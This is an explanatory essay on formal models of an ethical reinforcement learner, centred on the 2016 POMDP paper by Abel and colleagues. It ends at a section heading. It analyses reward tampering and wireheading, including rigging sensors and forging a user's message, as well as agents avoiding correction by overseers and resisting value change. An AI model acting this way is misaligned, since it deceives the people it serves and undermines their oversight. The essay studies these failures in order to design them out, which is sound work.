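# Learning People's Preferences While Acting on Them: A Formal Model of an Ethical Reinforcement Learner

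## The problem and the mathematics behind it

Machine ethics studies how machines should behave toward people and how to build machines that behave that way. One persistent difficulty is that a machine working among people should act on their desires, goals and preferences, but it rarely has full information about these when it starts, and it can learn much of this information only while it works.

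Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) formulated this difficulty as a single, mathematically precise decision problem in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*. All three were computer scientists at Brown University, and their paper appeared at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix, Arizona, on 13 February 2016.

A household robot that clears the kitchen table before dinner illustrates the problem. One evening papers cover the table, and the owner, Ruth, is out. She may want the papers filed, or she may have laid them out in an order she needs tomorrow. The robot has seen her tidy the room on some days and leave it alone on others. It has to decide within the hour, and leaving the table as it is would also be a choice that affects her.

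### Three designs for the robot

An engineer could write rules for the robot beforehand, such as never moving a page with handwriting on it. Or the engineer could have the robot collect examples of what Ruth approves of during a training period, then freeze the result. Or the robot could keep learning in service, so that each evening's work helps Ruth and also yields evidence about her. Abel and colleagues argued for learning in service, and much of their case is a critique of systems that other researchers had already built.

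Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, gave a small humanoid robot a procedure for refusing commands. The robot accepts a command only if it meets five conditions: the robot knows how to do the action, it is physically able to, it can do so now, its social role obliges it to, and the action violates no normative principle. One rule of inference combines the last two conditions. If the robot is obliged to bring about φ and is not permitted to leave φ undone, then φ becomes a goal. In the demonstration, a person orders the robot to walk forward at the edge of a table. Its sonar detects no support ahead, so it declines. When the person promises to catch it and repeats the order, the robot walks forward.

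The robot learned a new fact there, but no new principle. Briggs and Scheutz had written the safety rule by hand and included a slot for exceptions. Abel and colleagues objected that such a system cannot reason about conditions nobody encoded, and they expected its principles to fail in situations its designers had not foreseen. Ruth's papers would be such a situation unless the designers had accounted for papers.

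In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) wanted robots to perform only those actions that software can prove permissible under an ethical code. Human overseers choose the code and express it in a deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission. Their worked example has two hospital robots, one able to end a patient's life support and the other able to delay a costly painkiller. Of four candidate codes, only one allows a proof that both patients receive proper care, so the overseers should install that one. The appeal of this method is that the proof exists before the robot acts, whereas successful trials cannot rule out a failure on the next case. If the software cannot determine whether an action is permissible, the robot suspends it until humans decide.

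Abel and colleagues again objected that somebody must encode every ethical rule in advance, and that the robot can neither learn the rules nor decide well while it is unsure of them. They also pointed to a weakness that Bringsjord and colleagues had admitted: when people break their own obligations, the robot may derive contradictory duties. Abel and colleagues were too quick to claim that their own approach would avoid this limitation. A decision problem still returns an action when people misbehave, because misbehaviour is one more possible event in it, but a few pages later they list conflicts with people who act unethically among their open problems.

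MedEthEx, a medical ethics adviser that Anderson, Anderson and Armen built in 2006, falls between the first design and the second. It starts with a list of duties, any of which a stronger duty can override, and infers their order of strength from dilemmas paired with decisions. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, gives the example of a patient who refuses an antibiotic that could save their life. Such a system recommends that the nurse try again to change the patient's mind, but the nurse is free to ignore the advice. Abel and colleagues accepted this as a form of ethical learning, with the reservations that the duties still have to come from outside, that the system needs well-formed dilemmas, and that it is not part of a wider process of deciding and learning. They took much the same view of a neural network that Marcello Guarini trained in 2006 on cases labelled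 permissible or impermissible, and added that nobody could read the rules it had learned and that its classifications shifted with the mix of cases in the training data.

Neither MedEthEx nor Guarini's network can choose an action partly for the information it would provide, and someone else picks their examples. Ruth's robot can do this by sending her a message, or by filing one pile and seeing how she reacts. Whether either is worth the trouble depends on what information the robot already has and what is at stake.

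Abel and colleagues held that reinforcement learning has the "appropriate generality required to theorize about an idealized ethical artificial agent". Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that choose actions in sequence to collect as much reward as possible. The claim of generality rests on the framework needing only situations, actions and a number for how good each action is in each situation. The numbers can express anything from one person's taste in tidiness to a theory of justice. Other researchers also applied reinforcement learning to ethics, though seldom in the form Abel and colleagues used. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) sorted the literature up to January 2024 by type of method. They listed thirteen papers that give the agent several objectives at once, seven that infer a reward function from behaviour, and two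 that use the model described below.

### States, actions, rewards and values

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Abel and colleagues define it by five items:

- S, a set of states, each a complete description of the situation at one moment;
- A, a set of actions;
- R(s, a), the reward function, which assigns a number to taking action a in state s;
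- T(s, a, s′), the transition function, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- γ, the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts beside an immediate one.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Discounting multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 today.

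A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP the agent can see the state, so a policy need only name an action for each state. The value of a policy from state s is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows the policy from there on:

V^π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ = s, π ]

Here E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Q^π(s, a) is the expected discounted reward when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

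### When the agent cannot see the state

Ruth's wishes are part of the state because they determine how good it is to file her papers, but the robot cannot see them. Abel and colleagues argue that no real-world agent is fully aware of the state, especially when the decision depends on what people desire and believe. They therefore switch to the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) traces this model to work by Åström in 1965. Abel and colleagues credit its popularity in artificial intelligence to a 1998 article by Kaelbling, Littman (a co-author of the 2016 paper) and Cassandra.

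A POMDP has seven items, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ, Ω, O⟩. The first five keep their meaning, but the state is now hidden. Ω is the set of observations the agent can receive. The observation function O(ω | s′, a) gives the probability that the agent observes ω after it takes action a and the world moves to hidden state s′.

The agent also needs a distribution over initial states, which *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) includes in its definition of an MDP. Abel and colleagues supply it separately as a belief b, where b(s) is the probability the agent gives to hidden state s.

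After each action and observation the agent revises its belief by Bayes' rule. Abel and colleagues do not print the formula, but it follows from their definitions of T and O:

b′(s′) = O(ω | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(ω | b, a)

The sum updates the old belief to account for any change the action may have caused. The factor O then gives more weight to states that made the observation likely and less to the others. The divisor, Pr(ω | b, a), is the total probability of the observation, found by summing the numerator over all states s′. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

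The smallest useful model of Ruth has two hidden states, "file" and "leave", named for what she wants done with her papers. Say the robot begins at even odds and files one pile. If Ruth wants her papers left alone, she will complain with probability 0.8. If she wants them filed she may still complain, perhaps because the pile went into the wrong drawer, with probability 0.3. Filing does not alter her wishes, so the sum in the formula simply returns the old belief. Ruth comes home and complains:

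b′(leave) = (0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.73

The robot uses this belief to choose its actions. Suppose filing a pile earns +1 if Ruth wants it filed and −1 if she does not, and leaving it alone earns 0 either way. Before the complaint, filing had an expected reward of 0. Now its expected reward is 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × (−1), or about −0.45 with unrounded probabilities, so on immediate reward alone the robot should leave the next pile where it is. The expected value of a whole policy π is likewise Σₛ b(s) V^π(s), the sum of its value in each hidden state times the probability of that state.

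In an MDP, the agent could choose its action from the present state alone. A POMDP agent that used only its latest observation would go wrong. Suppose, for example, that the robot spends a few more evenings with Ruth. It starts from even odds and files one pile each evening regardless, and on the last evening she says nothing.

| Ruth's reactions, in order | Belief that she wants the papers left | Better next action on immediate reward |
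|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.22 | File |
| Complaint, silence | 0.43 | File |
| Complaint, complaint, silence | 0.67 | Leave |

The right action differs between rows even though the latest observation is the same in all of them. This is why Abel and colleagues define a policy for a POMDP as a mapping from histories of observations to actions. The history need not include the agent's own actions, because anyone with the policy and the observations can work them out. The agent also doesn't have to store the whole history. Each belief update uses only the previous belief, the action and the new observation, so the current belief retains everything in the history that is relevant to choosing the next action.

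The value of an action in a POMDP includes the value of the observations it may bring, since these can improve later choices. Messaging Ruth can therefore be the robot's best action, even though it files no papers and earns no reward in itself. The same calculation covers both learning and acting, so no engineer has to decide when the training period ends.

### What "idealised" means

Abel and colleagues call their agent an idealised ethical learner. The hidden state in their model includes the correct ethical utility function, which measures how good each action and outcome is by the standard the agent should serve. They idealise the agent by making three assumptions about what is available to it.

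The learner is assumed to have a correct model of everything except which hidden state obtains. Ruth's robot, for example, knows the true probabilities of complaint, 0.8 and 0.3. If Ruth actually complained eight times in ten whatever happened to her papers, her complaints would carry no information about her wishes, but two in a row would still raise the robot's belief in "leave" from 0.50 to 0.88. The assumption also makes "learning" narrower than the paper's title suggests. Abel and colleagues say that the reinforcement-learning problem for POMDPs arises when the agent does not fully know the transition dynamics. Their ethical learner already knows the dynamics and learns only which of the possible worlds it is in.

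It also starts from a correct prior, an initial belief that gives the right weight to every possibility. The worst error in a prior is leaving a possibility out. Suppose Ruth wants her papers sorted by date and left on the table. If the robot starts with probability 0 for that wish, the probability will stay at 0 forever, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero.

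The agent also has unlimited computation, so it can find the optimal policy however many histories it must consider. Real machines can compute exact solutions only for small problems.

The first two assumptions somewhat weaken the case against rule-based systems. Nallur observes that learning by doing spares the designer from taking a definite ethical stance, but the designer still has to supply utility functions and make sure that the agent could in principle derive ethical behaviour from what it observes. Bringsjord and colleagues need overseers who can write down an ethical code, while Abel and colleagues need designers who can write down every code that might be correct, along with the probabilities that connect each one to what people say and do. In return, the designers no longer have to know which code is right, which is a considerable advantage when a robot will work in a stranger's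 kitchen.

An agent that met all three conditions could still do the wrong thing. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, credit Abel and colleagues with a "true ethical utility function" that gives the word "moral" a definite meaning inside the model. But they object that the agent's policy is only incidentally moral, since the agent picks it for its expected reward. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the only reward in this model is the ethical one. It still has some force because the best action given the agent's belief may not be the best action in fact. After one complaint and one silence, the robot estimates a 0.43 chance that Ruth wants her papers left alone. If it can't ask her, it will file the next pile, and more than four times in ten this will spoil the order she had them in.

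## A goal that is fixed but unknown

Ruth's robot would do better to ask her before it files another pile, as long as asking is little trouble. But some early designs for agents that learn their goals give the agent a reason not to ask, because it can foresee that the answer will commit it to a goal that is harder to satisfy. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman designed their model partly to remove that reason.

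### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Since people have other goals, he expected very capable agents of this kind to come into conflict with them. He proposed value learners instead. The designer of a value learner has to specify what counts as evidence about the correct utility function, but does not have to write down the function itself.

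The agent considers complete histories, each of which lists all its observations and actions, past and future. It also has a set of candidate utility functions, each of which gives every history a number. In simplified form, it picks the action a that maximises

Σₕ P(h | e, a) Σᵤ u(h) P(u | h)

Here e is the history so far, and h is a complete history that may follow from it. The inner sum adds up the score of h under each candidate u, weighted by the probability of u given all of h, including evidence the agent has yet to receive.

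A forum essay, *Value learners & wireheading*, illustrates why that last detail matters with a drone that has to bring someone a sandwich but does not know whether they are at home or at work. Suppose that the two are equally likely, that a correct delivery is worth 1, and that finding out where the person is subtracts 0.1. If the drone scores its future deliveries by its present mixture of goals, a sandwich delivered to either address is worth 0.5, so finding out lowers the total to 0.4. If it scores them by the goal it will have once it knows the address, as Dewey's formula does, finding out gives a total of 0.9.

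The essay also points out that the inner sum is a number attached to each history, so the agent keeps the same utility function over histories throughout, even though it may seem to revise its values as it goes.

### Armstrong's formula and the agent that will not ask

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied when such an agent would interfere with its own learning. It might put leading questions to people, for instance, or wait until they are tired. The agent that Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, analysed picks the action a that maximises

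Σ_w P(w | e, a) Σᵤ u(w) P(C(u) | w)

The terms are as follows:

- w is a possible world, including what the agent itself will do in it;
- P(w | e, a) is the probability of that world, given the evidence e so far and the action a;
- u(w) is how good the world is according to candidate utility function u;
- C(u) is the statement that u is the correct utility function;
- P(C(u) | w) is the probability of that statement in world w.

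Predicting worlds from evidence is a standard task in artificial intelligence, but Dewey explains in *value loading* that the other terms are harder. C(u) might mean that u is true, or that people believe it. Someone must also decide how to add up utility functions that may have no common scale. The designer uses the probability P(C(u) | w) to specify how the agent learns. For example, if the agent trusts its programmers completely, a utility function that ranks cake above death has probability 1 in a world where they have said cake is better and 0 in a world where they have said the opposite. Armstrong also allows P(C(u) | w) to stay between 0 and 1, so the agent can remain morally uncertain even when it knows every relevant fact about its world.

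His test case, Cake or Death, takes its name from an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent assigns equal probability to two utility functions, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or kill three people. Before acting, it may ask its programmer, without penalty, whether cake or death is moral, and the answer will remove its uncertainty. There are three worlds: in w₁ it asks and hears "cake", in w₂ it asks and hears "death", and in w₃ it does not ask.

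**The naive agent.** Armstrong warns against the small but common mistake of writing P(C(u) | e, a) instead of P(C(u) | w) in formulas of this kind. The weights on the two utility functions then depend on what the agent knows when it chooses whether to ask. At that point, each weight is 0.5, whatever the programmer later answers.

The agent knows that it will do as the programmer says. If it hears "cake", it will bake one cake, which it scores at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it hears "death", it will cause three deaths, which it scores at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The two answers are equally likely, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1. If it does not ask, it will choose the higher-scoring option, three deaths, so not asking is worth 1.5. The agent therefore causes three deaths without asking.

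The agent judges its future acts by its present values. It counts the cake as only half good, although it would bake the cake only after learning that cake is wholly good. With P(C(u) | w) restored, the cake scores 1 in w₁ and the deaths score 3 in w₂. Armstrong's earlier forum post, *Cake, or death!*, calculates that asking is then worth (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2, so the agent asks.

The sophisticated agent can fail even with the correct formula. Suppose it has worked out from past observations that its programmer will answer "cake", so world w₂ is impossible. If the agent asks, it will be in w₁, where it is sure that cake is moral, and it will bake one cake for a value of 1. If it does not ask, it will be in w₃, where its values are still 50–50 because nobody has told it anything. Three deaths are then worth 1.5, so the agent again does not ask.

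The numbers 1 and 1.5 are the same as before, but the fault is different. This agent does use its future values to judge its future acts, but it can foresee which values an answer would give it and prefers not to acquire them. In other cases, it would prefer to ask. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, hearing "cake" would be worth 3, against 1.5 for not asking, so it would give up as much as 1.5 units of utility to hear an answer it already knew.

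One reader of *Cake, or death!* objected that an agent able to predict the answer already has the information that the answer would provide. The reply was that an agent that does not ask is in neither w₁ nor w₂. The reader then suggested that a "world" should also specify what would happen under each strategy the agent could follow, including what the programmer would say if asked. Defining worlds this way seems to remove the problem. Abel and colleagues later used much the same idea.

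### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's remedy borrows a fact about ordinary beliefs. Suppose an agent is about to observe either o or its opposite, and wants to know whether some hypothesis g is true. The average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely it is to reach each of them, is

P(g | o) P(o) + P(g | not o) P(not o) = P(g)

A Bayesian agent may expect to change its mind, but it cannot expect to change it in a particular direction. If it could, it should have moved already. Armstrong asked for the same discipline about values. For every utility function u and every action a,

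E[ P(C(u) | a) ] = P(C(u))

He called this "conservation of expected ethics". An agent can satisfy this rule and still learn. When it has no idea what the programmer will say, asking moves its probability for cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, and the average of those is 0.5. The sophisticated agent breaks the rule because asking is certain to move its probability from 0.5 to 1.

The rule does not cover statements that mix facts and values. Suppose the agent can make either three of an easy thing or one of a hard thing. It does not yet know which of the two things is easy, but it will find out before it has to act. If it gives each a 50% chance of being the moral option, it will make three of the easy thing, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose it foresees that a reliable source, if consulted, will say "the moral option is the hard one". The agent will avoid the source, because after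 hearing this it would make one of the hard thing, for a value of 1.

The equation above does not rule this out. Everything in the example is symmetrical between cake and death, so the agent's expected probability for each stays at 0.5 whether or not it listens. What changes is the connection between morality and ease. Armstrong therefore strengthened the rule so that it holds given any fact h:

E[ P(C(u) | h, a) ] = P(C(u) | h)

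Suppose h is "death is easy". If the agent knows that consulting the source would bring its probability for death to 0 given h, then that probability must already be 0 given h. The agent gains nothing by avoiding the source, since it will end up making the hard thing anyway.

Armstrong believed that his formula and the stronger rule together describe an agent with no motive to manipulate its own learning, but he did not know how to build one. One idea was to start from rough probabilities for values and facts and rescale them until the equalities held. He could not say whether this would work in general or whether extreme values would distort it. He also suspected that requiring the rule to hold for "any fact" might be too strong.

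### An agent that does not mind being changed

Armstrong then turned to a design he could specify completely. The agent follows one utility function u until it receives a signal to follow another, v. The signal passes through a random device that almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. When the signal arrives, the agent's utility becomes

v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u)

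plus constants left over from earlier changes. The arrow u→v stands for the signal getting through, and u→u for the device blocking it. The second term takes away what the agent expects to achieve under its new goal. The third pays it what it would have expected under the old one.

Suppose the agent expects to score 3 if it keeps its present goal, u, and only 1 if it has to switch to a new goal, v. After the switch it receives v − 1 + 3, which it expects to equal 3. If it expected to score 10 on the new goal, it would receive v − 10 + 3 and would again expect 3. Armstrong proved that this agent pursues u before the switch and v after it, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change.

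The drawback is that such a robot has no reason to learn. If Ruth tells it to leave her papers alone, it will switch without resistance, but it will never message her to find out whether she wants that. Abel and colleagues gave this as their reason for not following Armstrong. He had already conceded that the method produces only indifference. He wrote that designers could add a preference for learning, but this would upset the balance by an amount they could calculate.

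Another drawback is that the agent plans as if its present goal would last forever, so it will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now. A robot whose current goal is to clear the table might shred Ruth's papers if that is a second faster than filing them, even if it knows she is about to tell it to protect them. Armstrong also acknowledged an objection from Nate Soares and colleagues that the agent might let the equipment that changes its values fall apart, or build helpers that lack it.

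### The utility function as a hidden fact

Abel and colleagues kept Armstrong's assumption that there is a single true ethical utility function, which the agent can identify only through indirect signs. They made this function part of the hidden state of a POMDP. One can write each state as a pair (x, u), where x is the physical situation and u is the correct ethical utility function, and the reward function as R((x, u), a) = u(x, a). The agent knows R from the start but doesn't know u.

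This approach has a precedent in economics. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025), Cyert and DeGroot in the 1970s modelled people who are unsure of their own values as Bayesians learning an unknown parameter.

Abel and colleagues claim that their model differs from Armstrong's formula in two ways. One is that its objective stays fixed. When the agent's belief changes, only its estimate of what the objective will return changes, so the agent cannot make its objective easier by avoiding information.

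This describes the naive agent's mistake well but is not quite accurate about Armstrong's own formula. There the inner sum, Σᵤ u(w) P(C(u) | w), gives each world a fixed number, just as Dewey's gives each history one. The error was in the number for w₃, where three deaths scored 1.5 because neither utility function was fully correct. The POMDP has no such world, because either cake is moral or death is, whether or not anyone asks. Three deaths therefore score 3 or 0, and 1.5 is only the agent's estimate.

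The other difference concerns prediction, and it does most of the work. In the POMDP, the correct utility function helps to determine what the agent will observe. If b is the agent's belief, then the probability it gives to hearing "cake" is

Pr("cake" | b, ask) = O("cake" | cake, ask) × b(cake) + O("cake" | death, ask) × b(death)

If the companion it asks always tells the truth, the two values of O are 1 and 0, and the right-hand side is b(cake). The agent's forecast of the answer then equals its belief about morality, so an agent certain that it will hear "cake" is already certain that cake is moral. It values three deaths at 0 and a cake at 1, whether or not it asks.

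The agent can also be certain of the answer if the companion would say "cake" no matter what is moral. Both values of O are then 1, so the agent can predict the answer while its belief is still 50–50. Bayes' rule then leaves the belief at 50–50 after the answer too, and the agent will choose three deaths at an estimated 1.5 whether or not it asks. So it is never in the position of Armstrong's sophisticated agent, which knew that an answer would change its values but had not yet changed them.

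The mixed statement works out the same way. The hidden state must now cover both which option is moral and which is easy, so there are four possibilities. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.25 for each. The table compares this agent with one that leaves its values at 50–50 until it is told something.

| What the agent expects the source to say | Values stay at 50–50 until told: avoid source / consult it | Utility function in the hidden state: avoid source / consult it |
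|---|---|---|
| "The moral option is the hard one" | 1.5 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| "The moral option is the easy one" | 1.5 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| Either of these, at even odds | 1.5 / 2 | 1.5 / 2 |

In the top row, an agent that knows what the source will say has already ruled out the two states in which the moral option is easy. When it finds out that death is easy, it concludes that cake is moral and bakes a cake. It has no incentive to avoid the source or seek it out. In the bottom row, the agent does have an incentive to consult the source, because the answer could improve its choice.

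Here Armstrong's rule, the conservation of expected ethics, follows without any rescaling of probabilities. The designer writes down one joint probability distribution over values and facts, the robot updates it by Bayes' rule, and the conservation holds for every action that leaves the hidden utility function alone. The stronger version also holds if the action cannot affect the fact h, such as which option is easy. For other facts it can fail without doing harm, so Armstrong was right that "any fact" is too strong. For example, let h be the fact that somebody will say "cake" in the kitchen tonight. If the robot asks a question, it may learn a lot from the word, because the word may be an answer. If it does not ask, the word may come from the radio.

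### Why a free question never hurts

The table suggests that asking a question never lowers the agent's expected value if asking carries no penalty, takes no time that matters, and leaves the hidden state unchanged. The proof requires two facts about beliefs and values.

**Optimal value is convex in belief.** Fix any policy π. As before, its expected value under belief b is Σₛ b(s) V^π(s). The numbers V^π(s) do not depend on b, so this is a straight line when one plots it against the belief (or a flat plane, if there are more than two states). The optimal value V*(b) is the height of whichever policy's line is highest at b. Now mix two beliefs b₁ and b₂ in proportions λ and 1 − λ, and let π be the best policy for the mixture. Then

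V*(λb₁ + (1 − λ)b₂) = λV^π(b₁) + (1 − λ)V^π(b₂) ≤ λV*(b₁) + (1 − λ)V*(b₂)

because π can do no better at b₁ than the best policy for b₁, and likewise at b₂. This is what "convex" means. The curve sags between any two of its points, so being at one end or the other is on average at least as good as being in between.

When the number of steps is finite, the curve consists of finitely many straight pieces, a result that *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) credits to Sondik and Smallwood's work in the early 1970s. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that with infinitely many steps the curve is still convex but may not consist of straight pieces. The proof here needs only convexity.

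**The expected posterior equals the prior.** Write b_ω for the belief after answer ω. Since asking leaves the state alone, Bayes' rule gives b_ω(s) = O(ω | s, ask) b(s) ÷ Pr(ω | b, ask). Multiply by the probability of each answer and add up:

Σ_ω Pr(ω | b, ask) b_ω(s) = Σ_ω O(ω | s, ask) b(s) = b(s)

The last step holds because, in any state, the probabilities of all the possible answers sum to 1.

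**Putting them together.** The beliefs b_ω average out to b, and a convex curve is at least as high on average over several points as it is at their average. Therefore

Σ_ω Pr(ω | b, ask) V*(b_ω) ≥ V*(b)

The left side is what the agent expects if it asks and then acts as well as it can. The right side is what it expects if it acts at once.

We can check this with Ruth's robot, using the same rewards as before, +1 or −1 for filing a pile and 0 for leaving it. If the robot gives probability p to "leave", filing has an expected value of 1 − 2p, so with one pile to deal with, its optimal value is the larger of 1 − 2p and 0. Suppose it can message Ruth, who replies in a hurry and gives the right answer four times in five. At p = 0.5, the robot's expected reward without asking is 0. If it asks, half the time she will say "file", p will fall to 0.2, and filing will be worth 0.6. The other half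 of the time it will leave the pile and get 0, so asking is worth 0.3 on average.

At p = 0.1, the robot would file the pile without asking, for an expected value of 0.8. Even if Ruth says "leave", p rises only to about 0.31, and filing is still the better choice. No answer would change what the robot does, so asking is also worth exactly 0.8, and the two sides of the "at least as good" inequality are equal.

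The result is older than POMDPs. Philosophers usually credit it to I. J. Good in 1967, though London and Mohseni note that Frank Ramsey had proved a special case four decades earlier. It can also be argued for without curves, because an agent that receives free information can always ignore it and do what it would have done otherwise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes this point in terms of lotteries, saying that everything available to an agent that declines the information is still available to one that accepts it. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) gives a short proof of the same kind for sequences of decisions.

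*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) interprets the theorem to mean that a Bayesian agent trusts a better-informed version of itself. Armstrong's naive agent did not trust the version of itself that had heard "cake", because it expected that version to have different goals and waste effort on baking.

The theorem has conditions, and London and Mohseni list the known ways it can fail. The agent's choice must not change the probabilities of the states, its beliefs must come from a well-behaved prior, and it must expect to carry out its plans later. Other people's reactions can also make the theorem fail. If Ruth is offended that the robot had to ask, getting the message had a downside, which the theorem assumes it doesn't. If the question makes her want something new, the hidden state has changed and the second step of the proof fails.

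London and Mohseni also address a kind of ignorance that the hidden-state model handles less well. People are sometimes unsure what they want because they have not yet drawn the distinctions that matter. In their example, an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange until they notice that one wants the seeds and the other the rind. Their model lets an agent split an option into finer ones and choose the better version. The agent must not expect the option as a whole to turn out better or worse than it now thinks, a constraint closely related to Armstrong's rule. Suppose Ruth's robot values filing at 1, then realises that filing by date is worth 3 and filing by subject −1. If it would otherwise have been equally likely to do either, the average is still 1, but it can now choose to file by date. They prove that, under broad conditions, pausing for this sort of reflection has a strictly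 positive expected value. A POMDP agent can gain in this way only if its designers included both kinds of filing in the model from the start.

### Reward functions and reward events

So far the agent has had no reason to avoid learning. Nick Bostrom raised a different worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he argued that a sufficiently intelligent agent built to maximise reward would cheat by modifying its own reward signal. If a robot earns a point whenever Ruth presses a green button, it can earn points fastest by pressing the button itself.

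Abel and colleagues replied that this applies only to one form of reinforcement learning, in which the agent does not know the reward function and tries to maximise the reward events it observes. An agent that has the reward function can plan with it directly, judging each outcome by the function's rating. If the function is about Ruth's papers, an outcome in which the agent presses the button itself gets a poor rating. They added that such an agent is close to the utility-maximising agent that Bostrom himself had suggested as a way out.

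The reply is sound for an agent with the right function, but an agent may have the wrong one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem in a small grid world where the agent should collect diamonds and leave rocks alone. The agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the function directly.

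An ordinary reward maximiser cheats as Bostrom described, using the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds count as good and then collecting everything. An agent that judges the future by its current reward function leaves the tiles alone, as Abel and colleagues would predict. But if it also foresees that a corrected function would change how it acts later, it behaves like Armstrong's naive agent. To protect its current values, it avoids the user who could improve them and keeps collecting rocks.

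The 2016 agent does not have a settled function of this sort. It knows the rule R but not the hidden u, so it has to learn from evidence, and it could tamper with that evidence instead. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) tested this case, using "wireheading" to mean an agent subverting its own reward signal. Its agent tries to maximise the true utility function and treats observed reward as evidence about that function. If it sees reward r in state s, it keeps only the candidate functions for which u(s) = r.

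Everitt and Hutter proved that this agent behaves just like a plain reward maximiser, although it sounds like the one Abel and colleagues had in mind. When the agent observes a reward r, every candidate utility function still consistent with its observations assigns the current state a utility of r. The agent's estimate of the true utility is therefore also r, so it can raise the estimate just by raising r.

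Their example is a chess-playing agent that can reach either a neutral position or a lost one. Candidate u₁, the true one, assigns 0 to the neutral position and −1 to the loss, while candidate u₂ assigns them 0 and +1. The agent gives u₁ a probability of 2/3 and u₂ a probability of 1/3. It can also rig its sensor to report a reward of 1 whatever happens. If it rigs the sensor and loses on purpose, it will see a reward of 1 in a lost position, which is possible only under u₂. It will then be certain that u₂ is correct and that losing was worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both candidates, so the agent chooses to rig the sensor and lose.

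Everitt and Hutter traced this to a mismatch between two probabilities. The agent uses its knowledge of physics to predict the reading, and is certain it will be 1. It interprets the reading with a separate rule, which gives a reading of 1 after a loss a probability of only 1/3. They therefore restricted the agent to actions for which the two probabilities agree in every state that might result, which rules out rigging the sensor and losing. They showed that any permitted action satisfies a version of Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. Under this restriction, the agent rates a loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

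In a small simulation with ten candidate functions and twenty states, the plain reward maximiser always went to a state with a rigged sensor. The restricted agent used two states known to have accurate sensors to work out the right probabilities for the candidate functions. Under most settings, it could then choose only among states with accurate sensors. The theory covers one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences for later work.

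A POMDP removes the same mismatch without a special restriction, because it uses one observation function both to predict observations and to update beliefs. If the rigged sensor reports 1 under both u₁ and u₂, the report is not evidence for either. The probabilities stay at 2/3 and 1/3, and losing is worth −1/3. So Abel and colleagues' reply extends to an unknown utility function if the observation function is right about tampering. Everitt and Hutter considered a similar agent with a single joint distribution. They thought it would probably solve the problem, but feared that specifying how every possible interference affects the signal would be too hard in most settings.

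Everitt and colleagues reached a similar verdict in their later paper, where they call this design direct learning. They showed that the agent's only reason to influence the user's data is to make them more informative, under three assumptions: the data do not themselves affect the rest of the world, they carry information only about the intended reward function, and rewards do not depend on them. In the grid world, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as it can, and then collects diamonds. It ignores sources it knows to be unreliable. However, an agent that wants better information could still seek it in harmful ways, such as interrogating the user by force.

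The observation function is a weak point because the agent never sees the correct reward function, so it cannot check from experience how well people's messages match it. The designer has to supply that connection. But a real robot can learn from experience which messages will appear on its screen, so it is easy to end up with two models again, one learned and one supplied.

Suppose Ruth's robot learns that whenever it types "file" on her tablet, the message appears. Its designer has told it that messages from the tablet are right four times in five, without considering who might type them. At even odds on whether Ruth wants the pile filed, the robot expects 0.3 from asking her honestly. But if it types the message itself and then applies the designer's rule, its belief that she wants the pile filed will rise to 0.8 and filing will seem to be worth 0.6, so it will prefer to forge the message.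 If the robot used a single observation function that accounted for forged messages, typing "file" would leave the belief at 0.5 and the value of filing at 0, and the robot would ask Ruth.

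## Two ethical dilemmas worked through

The theorem about free questions guarantees that asking never lowers an agent's expected value. It doesn't show how much an answer is worth, or what the agent will do if there is nobody to ask. Both can be calculated for two small dilemmas in the 2016 paper, Armstrong's Cake or Death and a new one called Burning Room. Abel and colleagues call their solutions experiments, although each is a calculation short enough to do on paper. Their result for Cake or Death is correct, but their result for Burning Room depends on a belief they do not state, and at even odds it is wrong by their own numbers.

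### Cake or Death as a POMDP

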